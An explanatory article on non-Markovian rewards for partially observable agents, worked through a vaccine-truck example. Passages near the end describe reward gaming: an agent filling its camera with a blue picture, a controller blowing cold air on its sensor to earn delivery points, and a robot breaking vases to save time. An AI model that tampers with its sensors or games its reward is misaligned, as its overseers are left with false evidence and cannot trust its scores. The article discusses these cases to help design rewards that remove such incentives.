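# Non-Markovian rewards for agents that cannot see the full state of their environment

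## Agents, hidden states and per-step rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The agent receives a reward at each step and tries to make the total large. In most of the field's theory the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on what happened at that step. A non-Markovian reward depends on earlier steps as well. For example, a robot that earns a point for reaching the loading dock has a Markovian reward. If it earns the point only after passing through the security gate, the reward is non-Markovian, unless something in the robot's surroundings records that it went through.

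Many agents also cannot see the full state of their environment. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in a large office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. The robot may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, without knowing which. Rewards that depend on earlier steps are a particular problem for such an agent, because it may not know what happened at those steps. The standard model, described first, uses per-step rewards.

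### The parts of the model

The standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Suppose a refrigerated truck carries vaccine to a clinic. Each hour the hold is hot with probability 0.1 and otherwise cold, independently of the other hours. The onboard controller cannot see the true temperature, but it has a sensor that reads correctly with probability 0.9, whether the hold is hot or cold. After each reading the controller either passes the hour as safe or flags it for the clinic's staff to check.

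| Part | Symbol | In the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | s | hot, cold |
| Actions | a | pass the hour, flag the hour |
| Observations | o | a hot reading, a cold reading |
| Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s'), the chance that s' follows when the agent takes action a in s | the next hour is hot with probability 0.1, whatever s and a are |
| Observation probabilities | O(s, o), the chance of seeing o in state s | the reading matches the temperature with probability 0.9 |
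| Starting distribution | μ(s) | the first hour is hot with probability 0.1 |

Definitions differ slightly in what the observation depends on. Kaelbling and colleagues let it depend on the last action and the resulting state, while the textbook chapter *9.5 Decision Processes* has it depend on the state alone, as the table does. Both include the reward function in the model, but keeping it separate is convenient because the same truck can serve many different goals.

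The word "Markov" in the name means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters. When the observation always reveals the state exactly, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP.

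A run of the model goes as follows. The first hidden state s_1 comes from μ. The agent receives an observation o_1, drawn with the probabilities O(s_1, o), and chooses an action a_1. The world moves to s_2 with the probabilities T(s_1, a_1, s'), a new observation arrives, and so on until the last step, T (the number of steps, as distinct from the function T with brackets). Two records of this run need separate names. The history is what the agent has to go on when it chooses its action at step t:

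h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t)

The trajectory is what actually took place:

τ = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …, s_T, a_T)

Suppose on a three-hour trip the hold was cold, then hot, then cold, and the sensor read cold all three times. The chance of those readings, given those temperatures, is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8 per cent. The trajectory includes a hot hour that does not appear in the history.

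A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action for each history. Together with the model it fixes the probability of everything that can happen. For the first two steps, the probability of a particular run of states, observations and actions is

μ(s_1) · O(s_1, o_1) · π(a_1 | h_1) · T(s_1, a_1, s_2) · O(s_2, o_2) · π(a_2 | h_2)

and each further step adds three more factors of the same kind. Only the factors with π in them are open to choice. They contain histories and no hidden states, so the agent cannot act differently in two situations that have given it the same history.

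The policy depends on the whole history because an agent that cannot see the full state needs memory to act well. A policy that uses only the latest observation is much easier to handle, but Kaelbling and colleagues call it "hardly a promising approach" because their robot would do the same thing at every spot in the building that looks the same. Some randomness in the choice of action helps a little, since it can get the robot out of loops.

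### Rewards and returns

A per-step reward r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in hidden state s. Some authors write r(s, a, s') and let the number depend on the next state too. The difference is slight for planning, because averaging r(s, a, s') over the next states, weighted by their transition probabilities, gives a function of s and a alone.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

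G = r(s_1, a_1) + γ r(s_2, a_2) + γ² r(s_3, a_3) + …

With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the run never ends, and earlier rewards count for more. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step, rather than a preference for earlier rewards. For a task of known length, such as a truck journey, γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

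Because the world and the sensor are both partly random, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The standard aim is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

For the truck, suppose the reward is −1 for flagging an hour, hot or cold, because flagging takes staff time. The reward is −5 for passing a hot hour as safe and 0 for passing a cold one. The controller does not see these rewards during the trip. If it did, it could infer at once from a −5 that the hour had been hot. A reward that the agent can see therefore acts as a second sensor, and a careful modeller includes it among the observations.

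### From observations to a belief

A history grows with every step, and a policy that needs all of it soon becomes unmanageable. The usual remedy is to boil the history down to a belief: the probability distribution over the current hidden state, given the history. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b':

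b'(s') = O(s', o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability of s', found by adding up the chances of reaching s' from each state the world may have been in. The factor O(s', o) then corrects the prediction using what the agent saw, raising the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowering that of the rest. The denominator is the total probability of seeing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

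Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. At the start, the agent gives each of the three plain squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Every square the agent has seen looks the same, yet it is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, because an agent that started further west would probably have met the goal on the way.

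In the truck the prediction is trivial. Whatever happened before, the next hour is hot with probability 0.1, and all the work falls to the correction. A hot reading can come about in two ways. The hold is hot and the sensor is right, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or the hold is cold and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So

P(hot | hot reading) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

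A cold reading comes from a hot hold with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and from a cold one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives

P(hot | cold reading) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 0.012

The first answer is lower than the sensor's accuracy of 0.9 because hot hours are so rare that false alarms and true alarms are equally common.

Because the hours are independent, the belief about the current hour depends only on the current reading. A controller's belief is 0.5 after ten hot readings in a row, and it is also 0.5 after nine cold readings followed by a hot one.

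### Why the belief is enough

With a per-step reward an agent can throw away its history and keep only the belief, and it loses nothing by doing so. The reason starts from a single step. The agent does not know s, so it cannot know r(s, a), but it can work out the average:

expected reward of a = Σ_s b(s) r(s, a)

This is the reward in each possible state, weighted by the belief in that state. The history enters only through b.

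After a hot reading, passing the hour has an expected reward of 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5, against −1 for flagging, so the controller should flag. After a cold reading, passing has an expected reward of about −0.06, so the controller should pass. Over a hundred hours, it will on average flag 18 hours and pass one hot hour, for a total reward of −18 − 5 = −23. Without a sensor, the best it could do is pass every hour, for an expected total of −50. The controller cannot choose by the most likely state alone, because the two states are equally likely after a hot reading and the right action depends on the unequal penalties.

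Longer tasks follow by working backwards from the end. At the last step the best action depends only on the belief, as above. One step earlier, an action has two effects that count. It brings an expected reward, which depends on the belief, and it leads to some new belief. The chance of each observation depends only on the old belief and the action, and the update rule uses only the old belief, the action and the observation. The best total obtainable from the last two steps therefore depends on the present belief alone, and the same argument carries over to three steps, four, and any number. In symbols, with V_k(b) for the best expected return from k remaining steps and b' for the belief that follows from a and o,

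V_k(b) = max over a of [ Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V_{k−1}(b') ]

Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and the agent always knows its current belief. Gathering information needs no separate treatment. An action that earns no immediate reward but sharpens the belief gets credit through the second term, in proportion to how much it improves the agent's later choices.

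Kaelbling and colleagues raise the obvious worry that, under this construction, the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and the sensor, so its probabilities are the true ones and the belief-weighted reward is the reward the agent will get on average. This answer is sound as long as the model is correct. If the truck's sensor were right only 70 per cent of the time and the controller's model still had it at 90, the calculation would still go through, but the expected rewards would be wrong.

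The backward argument also depends on the reward being a sum of per-step rewards. Rewards from earlier steps are a fixed amount that no later action can change, so the agent can forget how it earned them. Each future reward depends on a single step, and the agent's present belief is enough to predict that step. With a reward for the whole trajectory, the value of a later step may depend on hidden states from long before, so the argument does not show that the agent can forget the past.

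### Where the model came from

The model began in control theory and operations research. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) traces the first studies of random processes under incomplete information to Shiryaev and Dynkin. He credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with proving that the belief is sufficient for a wide class of control problems. The most familiar early reference is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). In machine maintenance, a typical application, a controller has to make decisions about a machine whose internal condition shows only through its output. The model reached artificial intelligence in the 1990s, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, presented it as a formal basis for planning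 problems that AI researchers already cared about. Their 1998 paper is the source of the corridor and the office robot.

### The reward hypothesis

Throughout this work, researchers paid much more attention to the hidden state than to the reward. They assumed that a sum of per-step numbers could express anything one might want an agent to do. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the sum of the numbers the agent receives, one at each step.

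The reward hypothesis has much in its favor. If an agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends in a maze, the best policy is the one that gets out fastest. A chess program needs only +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The hypothesis has become a standard assumption in the field. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that researchers often assume reward to be general enough, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three implicit assumptions that the field should relax.

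Sutton's wording does not specify what the rewards may depend on. Murphy observes that most of the literature treats them as functions of the current state and action, or of the latest transition. This per-step form is what makes the hypothesis a substantial claim. Murphy thinks that rewards will in general have to be non-Markovian. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions on a goal under which the hypothesis is true, without accepting or rejecting it outright.

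The truck shows why one might doubt it. Hourly penalties are a reasonable way to account for staff checks and missed alarms. But the clinic mainly wants vaccine that still works, and if heat damage builds up, that depends on how many hours the vials have been hot since they were loaded. That total can't be determined from the temperature in any one hour.

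## Scoring a whole trajectory of hidden states

The most direct way to specify what the clinic wants is to give the whole journey a single score. A trajectory reward is a function R that assigns a number R(τ) to each trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T). R can use the trajectory in any way. For example, it can count the hot hours, check whether one event came before another, or depend only on the last state. The return, a discounted sum of per-step rewards, is a special case.

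The agent still chooses its actions from the history, and R then scores the states behind the observations. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected score,

J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) R(τ)

where P(τ | π) is the probability that an agent following π produces τ. A noisy sensor can give many different sequences of readings along the same trajectory, so one has to add up the probabilities of all the runs that share the trajectory τ and differ only in the readings.

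*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses a simpler model in which a state always gives the same observation. Each trajectory has exactly one observation sequence, so the sum has one term, although many trajectories may share that sequence.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses the same sum for goals that an agent either achieves or misses, so R(τ) is 1 or 0 and J(π) is the probability of success. One example has five positions in a row, and the goal is to reach either end and be in the middle one step later. The agent's position sensor sometimes fails. If it fails at the wrong moments, the agent can achieve the goal without any reading that shows it. Cifuentes remarks that an agent can achieve a goal of this kind without knowing it.

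### Past states, unseen states and late payments

A reward that depends on past states is easy to confuse with one that depends on a present state the agent cannot see, or with one that arrives late. The truck example can illustrate all three.

A perfect thermometer would show the controller that the hold is cold at the clinic's door. The controller would still need a record of whether the hold had been hot earlier, because the clinic's goal depends on past states.

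In the hourly task from the previous section, by contrast, the penalty of 5 for passing a hot hour depends only on the temperature in that hour, so the reward is Markovian in the hidden state. With a perfect thermometer, the controller could act on the current temperature alone.

A reward that depends only on the present hidden state and action can seem to depend on the past if one sees only the observations. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward for sitting on a sofa, but only if it has been to the toilet first. The agent observes only which area it is in, and the paper describes the reward as depending on the order of past observations. But the hidden state in this example records whether the agent has been to the toilet, so the reward is Markovian with respect to the hidden state,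 though not with respect to the observations.

Now suppose the clinic adds up the hourly penalties and applies the total at the end of the trip. The controller receives the penalties later, but every trajectory has the same total as before, so the same policy is best. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) formally defines pure delay, in which each reward arrives k steps late and any rewards still outstanding arrive at the last step. With discounting, the delayed rewards must be scaled up to offset the extra discounting, or the delay changes the return. Conversely, *RUDDER* (2018) takes a reward that arrives only at the end and spreads it over earlier steps while keeping the expected return the same.

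In practice, rewards that arrive late often also depend on past states. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights. It is hard to tell how much one switch of a light reduced congestion, so engineers wait and measure the vehicles' average travel time. In the paper's model, a reward arrives at the end of each interval and may depend on everything that happened during it. If that reward is a sum of per-step rewards, the best policy needs only the current state. With more general rewards, some tasks have no optimal policy that uses only the current state and the time since the last reward.

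### The truck over two hours

Let the trip last two hours, with the same truck and the same sensor. During the first hour the controller can only drive on. After the second reading it either delivers the vaccine or discards it. One hot hour is enough to spoil the load, and the clinic scores the trip as follows:

- R(τ) = +1 if the controller delivers and neither hour was hot
- R(τ) = −1 if the controller delivers and at least one hour was hot
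- R(τ) = 0 if the controller discards

If p is the probability, given the readings, that neither hour was hot, then delivering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the controller should deliver if this is above zero. The hours are independent, so p is the product of the probabilities that each hour was cold. From the previous section, an hour was cold with probability 0.988 if its reading was cold and 0.5 if its reading was hot.

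| Readings | Belief that the hold is hot now | Probability it was never hot | Value of delivering | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, cold | 0.012 | 0.976 | 0.95 | deliver |
| hot, cold | 0.012 | 0.494 | −0.01 | discard |
| cold, hot | 0.5 | 0.494 | −0.01 | discard |
| hot, hot | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | discard |

In the first two rows the belief about the current temperature is the same, but the best actions differ. This rules out every per-step reward on temperature. Under such a reward, the expected gain from delivering rather than discarding is

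Σ_s b(s) [ r(s, deliver) − r(s, discard) ]

and this has the same value in both rows, because b is the same. If the gain is positive, the controller should deliver after (hot, cold) as well. If it is negative, the controller should discard after (cold, cold) as well. If it is zero, the right behaviour is optimal, but so is every wrong choice in those two rows. So no per-step reward on temperature makes only the right behaviour optimal. Letting the reward depend on the next state does not help, since the next hour's temperature has nothing to do with the first hour's. What would help is to add to the state a bit that records whether the hold has ever been hot.

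Mahajan's *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* bases planning with beliefs on two properties: the agent has a rule for updating its belief, and the current belief is enough to evaluate the reward. When the reward depends on the whole trajectory of hidden states, the update rule still works but the second property fails.

With these numbers, a controller that uses only its current belief can earn 0.638 on average, barely less than the best policy's 0.640, because delivering after (hot, cold) nearly breaks even. If delivering spoiled vaccine scored −5 instead of −1, the controller could earn only 0.27, compared with 0.57 for the best policy.

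### Moving the score onto histories

The values in the table are already a kind of reward on histories, and the same step works for any R. Write h for a complete history, (o_1, a_1, …, o_T, a_T), including the last action. Define

R̄(h) = Σ_τ P(τ | h) R(τ)

This is the average of R over the trajectories that could have produced h, weighted by how probable each one is given h. For a history that ends in delivery, R̄ is the value of delivering in the table. For one that ends in discarding, it is 0. Grouping all possible runs by their histories then gives

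J(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) R̄(h)

Every policy has the same expected score as before, with hidden states gone from the objective.

This only works as a definition of a reward if R̄ does not change with the policy. To see that it does not, write out the joint probability of a trajectory and a history and collect the policy's factors at the end:

P(τ, h | π) = [ μ(s_1) O(s_1, o_1) T(s_1, a_1, s_2) O(s_2, o_2) … ] · [ π(a_1 | h_1) π(a_2 | h_2) … ]

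The second bracket contains only observations and actions, so once h is fixed, it is the same for every trajectory that fits h. Dividing this product by its sum over all those trajectories gives P(τ | h), and the second bracket cancels. The agent's choices are therefore no evidence about the hidden states beyond the observations the agent already had. That would change if someone with extra information made the choices. For example, a driver who could feel heat coming off the hold might discard the load for that reason, and the discarding would then be evidence of a hot hour.

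Armstrong (2018), in *Utility versus reward function partial equivalence*, does the same with scores for entire worlds, each of which includes the agent's history. The expected score given a complete history does not depend on the policy, because the agent has no choices left to make. It can depend on the policy when the history is unfinished. For example, after (cold, cold), the expected score is 0.95 if the controller will deliver and 0 if it will discard.

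*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the reduced form, a process with no hidden states in which the next observation and the reward may both depend on every observation and action so far. With a known model, one can turn any goal on hidden states into a goal for such a process. But the new goal may depend on the whole sequence of readings, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly. If each reading has two possible values, two readings give 4 sequences and ten give 1,024.

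### From one score to step rewards

A score for a complete history can also become a sum of rewards, one for each step. Bowling and colleagues do this for a utility function u that gives a number to every history, finished or not. When a transition t (one observation and one action) follows history h, the reward is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. So any utility over histories of finite length is a sum of step rewards, provided each reward may depend on everything that came before.

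R̄ gives values only to complete histories, so unfinished histories need values before one can compute step rewards as differences between successive values. Armstrong picks any reference policy and values an unfinished history at the expected score if that policy were followed from there. In the truck example, the reference policy always delivers. Before the first reading the value is 0.62, since both hours are cold with probability 0.81. A cold reading raises it to 0.78, and a second cold reading raises it to 0.95. Delivering then leaves the value unchanged and earns 0, while discarding lowers it to zero and earns −0.95. If the first reading is hot, the value falls from 0.62 to −0.10, and a cold reading after that raises it to −0.01. Discarding then earns +0.01. The action and the belief about the current temperature are the same in both cases, but the step reward for discarding differs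 because it depends on the first reading.

A different reference policy would change the step rewards but not the ranking of policies. On runs that never end, though, the choice can matter. Armstrong's counterexample has two actions, a and b, and a utility of 1 if the agent chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the reference policy always chooses b, every unfinished history is worth 0, so all the step rewards are 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer a. A reference policy that always chooses a would work, because the first b would then bring a penalty. Armstrong proves that the construction works for any reference policy as long as the effect of the agent's later choices on expected utility shrinks towards zero.

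Computing these rewards can be hard even for short runs. Armstrong's proof assumes an agent that calculates every expected value exactly. Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent or a limited outside observer may be unable to compute the increments, because doing so generally requires remembering the complete history.

### What the reduction leaves out

R̄ combines the goal with facts about the world and the sensor, so it changes whenever those facts do. Suppose the truck's sensor is right only 80 per cent of the time. After a hot reading the hour was cold with probability 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69, and after a cold reading with probability 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.97. The probability that the hold was never hot after (hot, cold) is now about 0.67, so delivering is worth about 0.35 and the controller should deliver, whereas with the better sensor it should have discarded. The clinic's goal is the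 same, and R still gives +1, −1 and 0 to the same trips. Anyone who kept R can work out the new values, but someone who kept only the table of R̄ has the values for the old sensor and can't tell from the table that they are out of date.

R̄ is also only an average, and often no function of the observations can recover the true score. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without running into obstacles. Its sensors label two neighbouring cells as the office, but only one of them is. A run that ends in the real office and one that ends next door can therefore produce identical labels, so no rule that reads only the labels can reward one and not the other. The conditional expectation still exists, but it gives both runs the same value.

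A further loss appears when the agent has to learn the model. Researchers often measure learning by regret, which is how much more reward an agent would have received if it had known the true environment from the start. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, shows that replacing a hidden reward by its expected value preserves the expected score of every policy but not its regret. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent has two actions, its observation never changes, and each of two hypotheses about the environment makes a different action best. If the hypotheses are equally likely, both actions have the same expected reward, and after the replacement the regret is zero whatever the agent does. Scored on the hidden states, an agent that knew the true hypothesis would do better at every step, and an agent that didn't know it could never learn to do as well.

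### Goals over what the agent observes and what the designer observes

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between subjective and objective goals. A subjective goal is a preference over sequences of the agent's own observations and actions. An objective goal is a preference over sequences of the designer's observations, and the agent receives the reward as an additional signal from outside. The designer may observe more than the agent does. If the designer observes the hidden states, R(τ) is an objective goal, and R̄(h) is the subjective goal that leads to the same behaviour under the current model.

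If each vial in the truck has a label that darkens permanently in heat, staff can read the labels on arrival and score the trip exactly, even though the controller could only estimate the score when it had to decide.

Much of the literature defines rewards on the agent's own observations. Armstrong's *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* leaves the reward out of the POMDP, then treats the possible rewards as functions of observations. This is convenient because the agent can always compute its own reward.

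In *Against rewards over observations*, Alex Turner argues against basing an agent's reward on what it observes. Even an ideal judge, moral and intelligent and with unlimited time, could not choose the right reward for every image the agent's camera could produce, because an image does not contain enough information about the world behind it. Whether a black image is good depends on what is happening in the dark, and an image of people dying is terrible if it is real but harmless if someone made it on a computer. A score for entire histories of the universe avoids this problem because it can give 1 to the histories that lead to a better world and 0 to the rest.

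Turner therefore thinks that one cannot tell what a reward on images encourages without studying the environment. Rewarding blue pixels might make an agent look for blue objects. But if the agent can put a solid blue picture in front of its camera, it will earn more by doing that. Turner concludes that "alignment isn't a property of reward functions" by themselves, only of a reward function in a particular environment.

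Turner suggested, without proving it, that there may be no reward on single observations whose best policies do what we want. One can prove this in the truck example. The latest reading is cold after both (cold, cold) and (hot, cold), so a reward based only on the latest reading and action cannot make the controller deliver in one case and discard in the other. Turner also noted that the argument does not apply to methods that grade whole sequences of observations.

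A controller can still exploit grades on sequences if the designer writes them carelessly. Suppose the clinic awards a point for every delivery that follows two cold readings, and the controller can now also blow cold air on the sensor in the first hour, which makes the next reading cold whatever the temperature of the hold. After a cold first reading, blowing cold air raises its chance of earning the point from 0.82 to 1. R̄ removes this incentive if the model covers the cold air, because the history includes the action. The second reading then carries no information, and delivering after it is worth 0.78 instead of 0.95. Interfering therefore lowers the controller's expected score slightly, from 0.780 to 0.778.

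Turner has since marked the post "No longer endorsed" because it treated reward functions as specifying goals. *Reward is not the optimization target* explains that in practice a reward is a signal that changes an agent's network during training, and that what the trained agent ends up wanting is a separate question. This is a good reason not to infer an agent's goals from its reward function, but it does not affect the narrower argument about using a reward to rank policies. A function of the current image must give the same number to every state that produces that image, however one trains the agent.

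Millidge, in *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, adds that an agent with a utility function on observations would lack object permanence, because it can value only what is in view. Millidge also describes an alternative, a utility function on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. This estimate can include things that are out of sight, but errors in it can make the score wrong.

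The main objection is that someone must still compute a reward on hidden states, and outside a simulator nobody sees those states directly. In a simulation, the designer can read the state from memory. The clinic's staff have delivery records, labels and perhaps a laboratory test. That is more evidence than the controller had, but it is still a history of observations, so the best score they can give is again a conditional expectation, given their history and their model. If they see only part of what happened, an agent may do well by their score and badly by R. Basing the reward on the designer's observations instead of the agent's therefore helps to the extent that the designer has better evidence or a better model.

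Some hidden rewards depend on differences that nobody could detect, as in Kosoy's example where the observation never changes. Kosoy proposes allowing rewards to depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal, even if the experiment lowers the reward. In the illustration, an agent that wants paperclips works levers on the outside of a closed box. The levers move machinery inside that bends scrap metal. The box has a window with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows the agent what it has made, but also sets the machinery moving wildly, which ruins the result. The agent can learn what the levers do by opening the shutter now and then, but to have any paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it has learned.

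## Tasks that no per-step reward can express

A per-step reward cannot express the clinic's goal, because the goal depends on whether the hold was ever hot, which the current temperature does not show. Many everyday tasks also depend on the past, but they differ in how much of it a scorer would have to remember, even one who could see the full state at every step.

### What the scorekeeper has to remember

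Some tasks depend on the order of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two examples. In one, bringing coffee is rewarded only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. In the other, serving food is rewarded only if the server's hands are still clean from an earlier wash. Computing either reward requires one bit of memory, which records whether a request is open in the first case and whether the hands are clean in the second.

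A "never" condition also takes one bit of memory. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching an office, provided it has not broken a decoration on the way. A penalty for each breakage would be Markovian, but it would not rule breakages out. The robot would still knock over a vase if that saved enough time, and then collect its reward at the office.

If a nursing robot must give a patient exactly one dose, the reward has to depend on whether the patient has received no dose, one dose or more than one. A reward for each dose would encourage the robot to give a second.

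Rewarding an agent for undoing a change can take far more memory. Suppose a cleaning robot moves ten chairs out of its way and has to put them back. The state shows only where the chairs are now, so whatever computes the reward has to store where they were. If each chair could have been in any of five places, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible arrangements.

In other tasks, a choice has to match an earlier one or differ from it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Scoring this task requires a memory of the first move. But if the robot always starts from the middle of the grid and its moves never fail, its position shows which way it set out. So whether a task needs extra memory depends on what the state records.

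### Two counterexamples

Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a per-step reward can express in a finite MDP, where the agent sees the full state. They gave the word "task" three precise meanings:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- a partial ordering of policies, from better to worse
- a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length

A policy here is a deterministic rule that gives one action for each state. A per-step reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. For each of the three meanings of "task", there are tasks that no per-step reward can express.

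In their main example, the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. Suppose a truck stops at two clinics and leaves either adult doses (A) or child doses (C) at each. The district wants one clinic to have adult doses and the other to have child doses, and does not mind which is which. The acceptable policies are therefore AC and CA, and the unacceptable ones are AA and CC. The route is the same whatever the truck leaves, so for any per-step reward r the returns are

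V(AC) = r(1, A) + γ r(2, C)

V(CA) = r(1, C) + γ r(2, A)

V(AA) = r(1, A) + γ r(2, A)

V(CC) = r(1, C) + γ r(2, C)

The same four terms appear in the first two lines as in the last two, so

V(AC) + V(CA) = V(AA) + V(CC)

If AC and CA both had higher returns than AA and CC, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, so no per-step reward can express the task. The equation still holds if the truck repeats its round, because each reward then counts once for every visit, with discounting, and the visits are the same under all four policies.

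Abel and colleagues add that the task remains inexpressible for any transition probabilities and any discount. Suppose actions do affect the transitions and some per-step reward ranks AC and CA above AA and CC. By a standard result about MDPs, changing the action in a single state can improve any policy that is not optimal, without making it worse from any starting state. But changing AC in one state gives AA or CC, which have lower returns, so AC must already be optimal. By the same argument, CA is optimal too. Both actions are then optimal at both clinics, so AA and CC are also optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

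A trajectory reward can express the task. Let R(τ) be 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they are the same. AC and CA score 1, and AA and CC score 0.

A per-step reward can make any single deterministic policy on states optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that one can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 whenever it does not. The district could therefore pick one acceptable plan, AC, and make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for adult doses at the first clinic and 1 for child doses at the second. But CA then earns nothing, while AA and CC earn 1 each. If the adult doses arrive too late for the first clinic, the agent will leave child doses at both clinics.

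For a similar reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a full ranking of policies. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the others. The trick of rewarding one policy's actions also works only if that policy depends on the state alone. In the truck with the noisy thermometer, the right action depends on earlier readings, so no reward based only on the current temperature and action can single it out.

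In the other counterexample, an agent starts in the left of two states, and one of its actions there keeps it in place forever. The designer wants it to take that action, and also wants a particular action in the right-hand state, which it will then never visit. A policy that differs from the desired one only in the right-hand state produces the same trajectories, so the two have the same expected return under any reward, even one that depends on the whole trajectory.

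The 2021 theorem establishes only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate it as holding for every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses every set of acceptable policies.

### Testing whether a reward exists

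One can test whether a task is expressible in a given environment. The expected return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on r(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues combine these inequalities into a linear program. Solving it either finds suitable rewards or proves that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the rewards must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard.

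They ran this test on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the clinic example, where AC and CA have no action in common.

Per-step rewards can express more sets of acceptable policies if those policies may have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the district accepts anything except child doses at both clinics. A reward of 1 for adult doses at each clinic gives AA a return of 2, AC and CA a return of 1 each, and CC a return of 0 (with γ = 1). But no per-step reward can make the returns of the three acceptable policies equal and higher than CC's, because by the equation above, if three of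 the returns are equal, so is the fourth. The original task, with only AC and CA acceptable, can't be expressed under either criterion.

### The axioms behind a per-step reward

Decision theory gives a more general answer. It starts from preferences between lotteries rather than from policies. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several possible outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on such preferences. Below, X, Y and Z stand for any three lotteries.

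- Completeness: one either prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if one prefers X to Y, one also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same toss between Y and Z, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

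Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that one always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Each condition is open to dispute. For example, Bowling and colleagues mention that virtues such as justice and mercy are difficult to compare, which is a problem for completeness.

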